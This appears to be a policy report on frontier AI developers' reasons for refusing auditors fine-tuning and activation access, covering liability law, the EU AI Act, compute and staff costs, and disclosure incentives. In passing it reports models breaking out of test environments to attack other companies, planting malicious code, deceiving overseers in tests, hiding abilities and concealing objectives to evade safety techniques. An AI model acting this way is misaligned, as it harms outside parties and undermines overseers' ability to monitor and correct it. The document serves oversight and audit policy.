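A developer can ask the auditor for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the developer's losses. An indemnity doesn't stop a hospital harmed by the modified model from suing the developer, and it is worth only as much as the auditor can pay. If the hospital wins $200 million from the developer, and the auditor has $10 million in insurance and $5 million in savings, the developer still has to cover the remaining $185 million.

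The developer could also promise to cover the auditor's liability. A developer is usually far richer than a non-profit auditor, which might reasonably refuse to accept a risk that could bankrupt it. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, so we don't know how often either arrangement exists. They include clear liability rules among the conditions for rigorous auditing to become widespread.

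### Computer misuse law

An indemnity can't protect anyone from a criminal conviction. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is a criminal statute that also lets some victims sue. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a company could fall under the Act's provision on recklessly causing damage by switching off a capable model's safeguards and leaving the model connected to outside networks.

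The argument is hard to apply to an auditor that believed its test environment was sealed. The provision applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage, and such an auditor didn't intend to access any outside computer. Cohen and colleagues cite the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program had spread across the early internet, but Morris had released that program deliberately. They acknowledge that no court had ruled on how the law applies to frontier AI models.

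In August 2026 a US appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the same law against the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's agents had entered Amazon accounts on behalf of the account holders, so the ruling offers little guidance on a model that leaves its test environment. In June an executive order directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which people use AI to break into computers. That could lead to more prosecutions, but it didn't change what the law prohibits.

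UK law appears to leave a similar gap. The basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain unauthorised access, which Mishcon de Reya thought was absent in the Hugging Face case. Another section covers recklessly impairing a computer, but only if the person knows the act is unauthorised. An auditor that misconfigured a sandbox by mistake would probably commit neither offence, though one that ignored a warning might be at greater legal risk.

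Cohen and colleagues recommend recording each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risk assessment and who approved it, because the record could help rebut a charge of recklessness. Keeping these records is a small burden compared with forgoing the test. A law protecting testers who act in good faith would give them more certainty about their liability.

### The EU's one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Someone who modifies the model can become the provider of the new version and take on some of these duties. An auditor might therefore worry that running a fine-tuning test would make the auditor a regulated AI developer.

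Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an auditor who fine-tunes a model is unlikely to become its provider. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential for large-scale harm). The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

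The chemistry test would fall far below that threshold. Training takes roughly six calculations per token for each weight in use. If the example model was trained on 20 trillion tokens, its original training took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so the one-third threshold is 4 × 10²⁴. Training three times on 2,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ calculations, or about a millionth of the threshold.

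If the auditor can't find or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a fixed one. For a model with systemic risk, that figure is a third of 10²⁵, still about 900,000 times what the chemistry test needs.

The threshold is only indicative, however. A small amount of training can remove a model's refusals, and someone could argue that this significantly changes the model's systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that most fine-tuning doesn't count. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

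An auditor is even less likely to become a provider if it tests a modified model and has it deleted, because it doesn't put anything on the market. A footnote in the European Commission's guidelines also suggests that control of the weights, which the developer keeps in hosted fine-tuning, may be important in deciding who modified a model. The footnote gives fine-tuning through a developer's interface as an example. These points may reassure the auditor more than the developer, which could remain responsible for the modified version.

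These rules concern duties under the AI Act, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, and don't determine who has to compensate the hospital. A developer therefore can't conclude from them that an auditor below the threshold has no civil liability, or that an auditor above it has taken over all of the developer's liability.

### Is liability the developer's real reason?

Neither OpenAI, in its August statement on the outside tests, nor Anthropic, in announcing its new conditions, cited liability as a reason to limit access. Both emphasised containment, monitoring and clearer rules. In their published general policies, the two companies and the Frontier Model Forum cite confidentiality and security. The companies' silence on liability doesn't rule out a private concern about lawsuits, since a company's lawyers may not want it to announce that it expects its model to hurt someone.

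An auditor who suspects that liability is the obstacle can ask the developer which legal claim it fears and what insurance, indemnity or division of responsibilities would be enough for it to grant access. If the developer fears a lawsuit over a modified model with hacking tools, that shouldn't be a reason to refuse a chemistry test without tools or a session in which the auditor reads activations.

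Refusing the auditor also removes only part of the developer's exposure, because a developer that wants to know how dangerous its model could become has to run elicitation tests on the same kinds of dangerous versions itself. OpenAI's own staff were running the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and no outside auditor had asked for it.

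## Testing the claim that deep access takes too much work

In the clearest published case of a developer citing workload, OpenAI said it had outsiders review its harmful fine-tuning of gpt-oss, rather than repeat it, because the work took too many resources and too much specialist expertise.

The claim that deep access takes too much work is believable for the project in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The project imitated a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, using the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Few non-profits have that money or software. But an auditor with hosted access would use the developer's machines and software, so other organizations' lack of them is a reason for the developer to host the experiment. The developer would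 have a reason to refuse only if it couldn't spare the machines or the people who run them.

### What the gpt-oss reviewers could do

The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and methods, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. METR also read transcripts of tests on o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had trained similarly.

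The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether models can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier version had overstated how well models did, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all of them. METR also asked for training data closer to that test, and OpenAI added some, so an outsider influenced what went into a dangerous training run while OpenAI did the engineering.

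METR (2025) later described the review's narrow limits. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR asked how OpenAI decides that a model has reached "High" capability, the level that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but didn't show them to METR.

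Even a generous review of this kind can't establish that the developer ran the experiment correctly. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviewing a method can't catch implementation errors or problems that appear only when the test runs. If a bug made the training software skip nine-tenths of the chemistry data, the model would seem less dangerous than it could become, and reviewers reading a description of the intended run might never notice.

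SecureBio could go further because OpenAI let it test the fine-tuned model directly, both with automated tests and by hand. So in 2025 OpenAI could host a deliberately dangerous version of a model for an outside tester, although SecureBio had not run the training itself.

### The computing bill

An auditor's fine-tuning job is usually much smaller than OpenAI's project. Suppose an auditor fine-tunes the example model on 100 million tokens, 50 times as much text as in the 2,000 chemistry examples. At six operations per token for each of the 100 billion weights in use, the job takes 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. A GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs most AI models, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One GPU would need 150,000 seconds, or about 42 hours. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour, the job would cost $125.

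The actual cost would be higher because the machines have to hold all of the example model's weights in memory, even though it uses only a tenth of them for each token. That takes 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 16 if they come in servers of eight. Training also needs memory for other numbers, such as the gradients. A common way of updating every weight needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 16 terabytes in total, which would fill 200 GPUs. Training only a small set of added weights avoids most of this extra memory use.

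Idle machines also cost money. If the developer reserves 16 GPUs for the auditor for four weeks, it gives up 10,752 GPU-hours, even if the auditor doesn't use them all. The first training run seldom works well, and an auditor might need 30 runs to find good settings and compare datasets.

Reinforcement learning takes far more compute because the model has to write its own attempts before it can learn from them. These attempts can be long. The smaller gpt-oss model averaged more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on a mathematics competition. If the example model makes 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens at each of 1,000 tasks, and repeats this for 20 rounds, it produces 6.4 billion tokens.

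Training on those tokens takes about 2,700 GPU-hours. Generating them takes a third as many operations, but GPUs are much less efficient at generating text than at training on it. If they are a tenth as efficient, generation adds about 8,900 GPU-hours. The auditor also needs tasks, a grader that the model can't easily fool and, for some tests, simulated computers for the model to practise on.

| Use of the example model | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
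|---|---|---|
| Chemistry test: 2,000 examples, three passes | 2.5 | $8 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 42 | $125 |
| 30 such runs | 1,250 | $3,750 |
| 16 GPUs reserved for four weeks | 10,752 | $32,000 |
| One reinforcement learning run | 11,600 | $35,000 |

These costs are small for a frontier developer. Training the example model on 20 trillion tokens would have taken about 8 million GPU-hours, roughly 700 times as many as the reinforcement learning run. Outside reviews have also cost more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research spent about $400,000 in API credits on AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face incident.

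A developer could object that the cheap experiments aren't worth running. Wallace and colleagues briefly tried to improve gpt-oss's hacking skills with ordinary fine-tuning on examples and found that it helped very little, which is partly why they relied on reinforcement learning. If the chemistry auditor's small job brings out no new skill, a well-funded attacker might still bring one out. Small jobs are better for testing how easily someone could remove a model's refusals. An auditor who wants a worst-case estimate of skill should ask for reinforcement learning and expect to discuss the budget.

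### Tools the developer already has

A commercial fine-tuning service has to handle uploads, queues and billing, and keep thousands of customers' data separate. A single audit needs much less. An employee can fine-tune the model on the auditor's data with the company's internal training software, check that the job finished, and give the auditor a login to the resulting model.

Developers already retrain new models for their own tests. OpenAI makes helpful-only versions with an extra stage of reinforcement learning, as it did for ChatGPT agent and gpt-oss. The staff who make those versions know how to train the model and run the result. An auditor's fine-tuning job would add a new dataset and some supervision, though it might also take up the time of the same few people.

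Reading activations requires different tools. A model as large as the example model runs across many GPUs, each of which may compute only part of a layer. The software that serves customers processes many requests together and overwrites most activations almost immediately. To return one layer's activations, an engineer has to add code that collects the pieces, matches them to the auditor's request and copies them before they are overwritten. This code can slow the service and may break when the software changes.

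Recording activations produces a manageable amount of data. One layer's activations take up 20 kilobytes per token, so a model writing 50 tokens a second produces one megabyte a second for that layer. The developer can also avoid interfering with customers by running a separate copy of the model on slower research software, though this requires reserving more GPUs.

How much of this work remains depends on the developer. Anthropic already has the tools its researchers used on Claude Mythos Preview, so it would mainly need to let an outsider use them safely. A developer that has never studied its models' internals would have to build such tools first. It has a better case for asking the auditor to wait, but lacking the tools also limits what it knows about its own model.

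### The fine-tuning service OpenAI is closing

OpenAI has also built fine-tuning tools for outsiders. Its *Fine Tuning* documentation describes commands for managing training jobs, testing the graders used in reinforcement learning, and controlling permissions for fine-tuned models. An auditor could reasonably have asked OpenAI to adapt this service, but the company is now closing it.

OpenAI is phasing out new fine-tuning jobs in three steps, according to its deprecation notice. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2, it cut off organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027.

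They can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying ones, which in some cases will be soon. GPT-4.1 is due to shut down on January 14, eight days after the last fine-tuning jobs. A version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page from earlier in the year listed October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned o4-mini.

OpenAI gave no reason in the notice. Tessl, a software company, reported the closure under a heading about newer models reducing the need for fine-tuning. It also noted that OpenAI's 2025 advice to businesses had compared a fine-tuned model to a tailored suit.

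OpenAI's fine-tuning service never fully met auditors' needs because it covered few models, a limit that a customer noted in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*. To meet those needs, engineers would have had to adapt it to newer models, remove its content filters and add stricter controls on who could use the result.

Still, the service is a precedent for hosted fine-tuning, though it will be less useful as one after it closes. Paying customers helped justify the cost of maintaining it, and if OpenAI kept it running only for a few auditors, the whole cost would be for their sake. From January, an auditor may do better to ask OpenAI's staff to run jobs on the internal training software, which the company still needs for its own models.

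### Testing time and delay to release

The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues contrasted this with the week or less that evaluators had with some Claude models in 2025. Testing periods in 2026 have varied, but published examples still fall well short of 20 business days:

| Auditor and model | Year | Time |
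|---|---|---|
| METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | About a week for most of the work |
| UK AISI and Apollo Research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | Less than a week |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2025 | Two weeks |
| UK AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | Three working days |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Eight days, including a weekend |
| METR, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | Ten business days |
| Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Three days |

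Delay could easily be the largest cost of an audit. If a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day, postponing its release by four weeks would cost $140 million, thousands of times the computing bill for the chemistry test and the reserved GPUs. A developer that expects a rival to release a similar model next week may consider the delay even worse than a $140 million loss.

But an auditor can have 20 business days of access without delaying the release by that long. According to miclchen, METR received its first version of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025 and had preliminary results by August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7, 20 business days after METR first got access.

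Auditors can also start testing while the developer is still training the model. Charnock and colleagues, drawing on work by Apollo Research, point out in their paper on embedded assessments that developers can offer unfinished versions through the same kind of interface as released ones. They consider this relatively inexpensive, and the tests can run during training without delaying the release.

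An early version of the model may differ too much from the final version for its test results to apply. The auditor can use the early version to find suitable settings and fix broken tests, then repeat only the most important runs on the final version. For the chemistry test, repeating the training takes 2.5 GPU-hours, although the auditor still has to question the model and check its answers. Deep access to a model already on sale doesn't delay its release, but any danger it reveals may already have reached the public.

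### Which costs return with every audit

Staff time is harder to estimate than computing. Charnock and colleagues explain that auditors working inside a company may need background checks, company laptops, supervised workspaces and escorts, which take up the time of engineers, security staff, lawyers and managers. They add that companies already do much of this when they hire an employee. Sealed hardware or encryption would require further work.

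An audit can also need more support as it proceeds. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but stayed for six because they needed to clarify questions and fill gaps in an earlier version of their report.

Developers pay for much of the preparation only once, or once for each new model:

| Work | First audit | Each new model | Every audit |
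|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Set up a way to submit data and delete modified models | Adapt it to the new model | Run jobs and investigate failures |
| Activations | Build tools to collect or change them | Update and test the tools | Help the auditor use them |
| Security | Review the whole arrangement | Check what has changed | Vet new people, monitor the work, close accounts |
| Legal work | Draft a standard contract | Usually little | Agree the scope and review the report |
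| Computing | Test the system | Test it again | Run the experiments and reserve GPUs |

Suppose the initial setup takes three engineers three months, and each audit then takes one engineer full-time and one security specialist half-time for four weeks. If each person costs $600,000 a year, the staff time costs $450,000 for setup and about $70,000 for each audit. Including setup, one audit would cost about $520,000, but ten would average about $115,000 each. These figures are guesses, and a developer that refuses access because of the workload should be able to replace them with its own.

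OpenAI has already prepared some reusable material. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received a setup guide written for third-party assessors and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. These were for testing through the ordinary developer interface, with no mention of fine-tuning or activations, but similar material could be prepared for deeper access. A long-term arrangement would save more work, because the auditor's staff would already know the systems and have the necessary permissions.

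Staff time may be a bigger constraint than money. The few engineers who understand a new model's training and serving software are likely to be busiest just before its release, which is when auditors usually want access. Charnock and colleagues warned in January that companies may lack staff experienced in setting up the necessary safeguards, and that the experienced staff they do have may be too busy. A developer in that position can reasonably ask an auditor to start earlier, wait until after the release or share a time slot with another auditor.

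Auditors have limited staff too. Charnock and colleagues expect the relative burden of embedded assessments to be greater for auditors than for developers, because few organisations are qualified to do them. An auditor that asks for four weeks of deep access should therefore be able to say who will use it. If the developer still says the work is too much, the auditor can ask how many weeks of staff time it would take and how many of those are for setup. A developer that has already set up deep access for one auditor can't cite the full setup time as a reason to refuse the next.

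## Looking for fear of unwelcome findings

A developer could have the engineers and hardware for a test, trust the auditor with its secrets, and still prefer not to see the result. No company is likely to give that as its reason for refusing access, so evidence for this motive has to come from how companies behave and what they stand to lose.

### What a finding can cost

Most frontier developers have published safety policies that set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise extra precautions if a model crosses one. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of the development of GPT-6 Astra after its own tests showed large advances in hacking, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). OpenAI classified the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its policy. The finding delayed Astra, but Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that the model was still on track for a wide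 release.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is about $184 million a day. If a new model would have raised revenue by 5%, each week of delay in releasing it would cost about $65 million in sales.

A company has less to lose from an unwelcome finding if it loosens its policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exchange in which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The change gives Anthropic less reason to fear what an auditor might find.

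Some findings also create legal duties. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours starting in January 2027. Most audit results wouldn't count as incidents. For example, SB 53 covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but not deception during a test designed to provoke it. However, SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that has read a bad audit report has to be more careful about what it tells the public.

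### What knowledge of a danger does in court

An audit report describing a danger makes it much easier for a victim suing for negligence to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm, and it can also increase the damages. In 1981 a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over the fuel tank of the Pinto, a small car that could catch fire when hit from behind. Ford's own crash tests had shown the weakness, and the company had sold the car without fixing it.

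A lawyer could conclude from such cases that a company is safer not knowing, but courts also consider what a careful company would have found out. A developer that refused an $8 training run on chemistry questions would struggle to explain why it never checked, especially if an auditor had asked in writing. Running the test and fixing any problem would give the developer evidence that it took care. The worst legal position is to know about a danger and do nothing, so legal risk is a reason to avoid a test mainly if the developer doesn't intend to act on the result.

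Lawyers can sometimes keep a test confidential by commissioning it as part of their legal advice. This is hard to do with an audit meant for publication, so a developer might run a test privately and still refuse to let an auditor run it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. In the original filing, an S-1, the company told investors that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company warned its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

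A company that has told investors this can't easily argue that its existing tests are good enough to make deeper outside ones unnecessary.

The amendments added a safety threshold. On November 2 Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. On November 10 it said it had met the definition. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR had published an assessment of the acceleration on November 5, but the dates don't show whether it influenced Anthropic's change.

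The State of AI points out that risk factors in a prospectus are legal representations, for which a company can be liable to people deciding whether to buy its stock. Anthropic had discussed extinction risk for years without that liability. Investors who lose money can sue if a company left out a material problem it knew about, but the company may not know about a problem that no auditor has looked for.

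Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each. If an audit finding lowered the price by 1% from the middle of that range, Anthropic would raise about $593 million less.

Some findings that worry safety researchers might not bother investors. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An auditor's report that AI is quickly improving AI could therefore raise the share price, though a report that the model deceives its users probably wouldn't. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expected safety failures to affect investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, security costs, slower deployments and lost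 trust among business customers.

### Why deeper access finds more

Two of METR's assessments of Anthropic show how much access can matter. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 through the ordinary developer interface, on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model did so well that the tasks could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. With a little extra information from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

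METR then got far more information for its study of research acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two assessments addressed different questions, and neither involved fine-tuning or activations. Even so, an auditor with only the developer interface could not have reached the conclusion about the threshold.

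Preparing for an auditor can also turn up problems. Anthropic found the fourth of its hacking incidents while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Fine-tuning and access to activations would let auditors check some of the things Anthropic is least sure about. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among other limitations, that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and might recognise tests more often than it believes. Either check could reassure the company or force it to revise a published claim.

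### Skills that only fine-tuning reveals

A developer can fairly object that outsiders will misread such results. For example, a company might set its weapons threshold at 70 points on a chemistry test, and its model might score 64 with the best prompting and 73 after an auditor has fine-tuned it. If customers can't fine-tune the model, they can't get the 73-point version, so a headline saying the product had crossed a weapons threshold would be misleading.

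The score of 73 still matters if someone steals the weights, if the company later sells fine-tuning, or if users find prompts that bring out the same skill. It matters even more if the model had been deliberately underperforming. To help tell whether the model learned the skill in training or already had it, an auditor can train an older, weaker model on the same questions. If the older model also scores above 70, the training data probably taught most of the skill. If it barely improves, the new model probably had more of the skill to begin with, though it may just learn faster.

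The objection is a good reason to report both scores, along with how much training the auditor used and who could repeat that training. But it doesn't justify refusing the test, because the developer needs the higher score to know how well it must protect the weights.

Findings from activations are even easier to misread. A newspaper might report uncertain evidence from a probe that a model knew it was being tested as proof that the model was plotting. A developer that fears this can ask to publish a reply alongside the audit.

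### What would count as evidence

Behaviour is evidence of a hidden motive only if a company without that motive would be less likely to behave that way. Suppose an auditor initially gives a 20% chance that fear of findings is a main reason a developer refused access. Nearly every developer insists on approving publications, say 95% of those that fear findings and 90% of those that don't. Learning that this developer does so raises the estimate only from 20% to 21%. Forbidding an auditor to mention that the developer removed text is probably rarer. If 60% of developers that fear findings and 15% of the others do that, learning of such a ban raises the estimate from 20% to 50%.

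These percentages are invented, but the method helps in weighing the signs a regulator or board member might see:

| What the developer does | Why it could point to fear of findings | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the right to block a report on any ground | It could bury a bad result | The lawyers used a standard contract |
| Forbids the auditor to mention refusals or cuts | Readers can't tell that evidence is missing | Mentioning the cut would itself reveal a secret |
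| Allows a test on an old model but not on a new one | The result can no longer delay a release | The new model is more secret and more dangerous |
| Refuses even if only its own board will see the result | Publicity can't be the problem | Security or workload |
| Has never run the test itself | It may not want to know | The test is new or has little value |
| Stops inviting an auditor that criticised it | It may be punishing the auditor | The auditor made mistakes or lacked staff |

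The best evidence that a developer does not fear unwelcome findings would be that it published a damaging result nobody else could have discovered, or invited a harsh critic back. A developer could also agree before a test that the auditor may publish its conclusion, whatever it is.

### Who approves the report

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in November 2025. Under one excerpt, the auditor must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing or disclosing its research. The answers of unreleased models are confidential, and so is any work the auditor created or discovered by using those models. Another excerpt makes the contract's terms confidential.

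For an ordinary pre-release test, part of this restriction ends when OpenAI releases the model, because whether a model counts as unreleased depends on its status on the proposed publication date. But the definition includes "versions and snapshots" of models. OpenAI would normally never release a helpful-only version or one that an auditor had fine-tuned, so results from those versions could stay confidential long after the product goes on sale. A third excerpt ends confidentiality after two years for information that isn't a trade secret. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and an auditor's contract may combine the terms differently.

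The excerpt doesn't limit the grounds for refusing approval, so its wording would let OpenAI block a report for being embarrassing. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. It approved Apollo Research's report on o1, which described the model deceiving its overseers in tests. Nobody outside OpenAI and its auditors knows whether it has rejected others.

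Anthropic accepted narrower terms for METR's November assessment. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Under OpenAI's published terms, an auditor might need permission even to disclose that something was missing.

### Auditors who want to be invited back

When access is voluntary, auditors can end up writing gentler reports even if no developer refuses them anything. An auditor that expects to need access to the next model may soften its wording or drop a request it thinks will annoy the company. Lawrence Chan's remark to Axios about staying on companies' "good side" is consistent with this, but Chan was talking about access in general and gave no example of an auditor softening a finding.

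In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compared this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

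In October Anthropic set out independence criteria for its evaluators, including that they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The criteria don't cover friendships or the hope of being invited back. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that if auditors publish as much of their evidence as possible, other scientists can see which of them are rigorous, and companies will find it harder to get away with choosing overly friendly ones.

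UK AISI, which reported Mythos 5's attempt to plant malicious code, did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release. Other auditors could easily take that as a warning. But Anthropic had also paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and UK AISI had admitted mistakes in running its own tests. Anthropic also let METR test Mythos 5.1, even though METR had already criticised it in public. On October 23, Anthropic released its own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside an independent report on the same incident, which suggests that Anthropic and UK AISI were still cooperating. If Anthropic has since let UK AISI test its newest models, it is much less likely that it was punishing UK AISI.

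### METR's October review

In October 2026 Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

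Anthropic left some examples in its internal report out of the public version, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So in at least one case, the public report would have given readers too favourable an impression.

Anthropic's August statement about research speed had a similar problem. It said publicly that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but hid how close it was to two and how uncertain the company was.

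Anthropic could have had ordinary reasons for both omissions, since examples of weak monitoring could help an attacker and exact figures on research speed could help a rival. But it could have told the public that its monitoring had known gaps, or that the factor was "about two", without helping either much.

Anthropic did not use its veto over the October review, which counts in its favour. METR made small changes after hearing from the company, mostly to clarify wording, but kept all its conclusions.

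### What departing staff have said

Former employees may know why a company refused a request. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to The State of AI, Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

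These statements make it more believable that commercial pressure affects safety decisions. But neither, as reported, describes a company refusing an auditor because it feared what the audit would show. Robinson would have been well placed to see unwelcome findings in that old job, so a regulator looking into access at OpenAI could usefully ask Robinson about specific requests.

### Bad news that companies let out

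Developers have published, or allowed auditors to publish, a lot that makes them look bad. They could hardly have hidden some of it. When a model breaks into another company, the victim may find out and go public, so disclosing the attack is only weak evidence of openness. Publishing results that exist only on the developer's own machines is stronger evidence. For example, Anthropic didn't have to publish its finding that Claude Mythos Preview often recognised tests without mentioning it, and nobody else could have made that finding.

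Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several other admissions in Anthropic's August report, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Customers and competitors were unlikely to discover either from outside.

Anthropic also let METR publish a blunt review of its February risk report. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a survey about how employees used the model. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It published reviews of both the original report and a revised version, and recommended that readers use the review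 of the original.

A company can disclose the facts and still resist an unwelcome interpretation of them. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. By August 31 it had backed away from that view and acknowledged two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. The letter's explanation may have been an honest first impression that changed with better evidence, or the company may have preferred the explanation that did less damage. An outside auditor with its own access to the model wouldn't have had to rely on the company's interpretation.

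### Whether ordinary caution explains the same facts

If a company fears bad findings, it should cut unflattering details from an auditor's report more often than equally sensitive flattering ones, whereas a company protecting its secrets should cut both equally often. A company checking accuracy should be able to show the auditor the error, and one holding a report back out of caution should release it after fixing the danger.

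METR could test this, because it has seen the public and private versions of several Anthropic documents. It could sort passages by how sensitive they are and whether they flatter Anthropic, then compare how many of each kind Anthropic removed. If Anthropic had cut 30 of 50 unflattering passages but only 10 of 50 equally sensitive flattering ones, confidentiality would be a poor explanation for the difference. The withheld monitoring examples and the vaguer statement about research speed suggest selective cutting, but two examples are too few to establish a pattern.

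This evidence shows that developers have strong reasons to dislike some findings, and that OpenAI reserved the power to block reports. None of it concerns a refusal of fine-tuning or internals access, so it doesn't show that any developer has refused such access to avoid such findings. Records of refused requests, blocked reports and internal discussions would settle much of the question, but companies don't publish them, and their contracts may prevent auditors from doing so.

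The public evidence also covers some companies better than others. Most of the examples that make Anthropic look selective exist because it let METR compare its private claims with its public ones and publish the result. METR can't make the same comparison for xAI, which hasn't taken part in its risk assessments. A regulator who judged companies by the number of embarrassing public examples would therefore be hardest on those that had let auditors see the most.

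## Choosing privacy-preserving infrastructure

A developer can limit what an auditor sees and takes away in several ways. The simplest methods keep the weights from the auditor without special hardware or cryptography. More elaborate methods mainly protect other things, such as the auditor's test questions.

| Option | Hidden from the auditor | Hidden from the developer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
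| Hosted access with a fixed list of operations | Weights, and any internals not on the list | Nothing | Building the interface |
| Supervised room on the developer's site | Whatever the developer keeps off the room's machines | Nothing | Staff time and travel |
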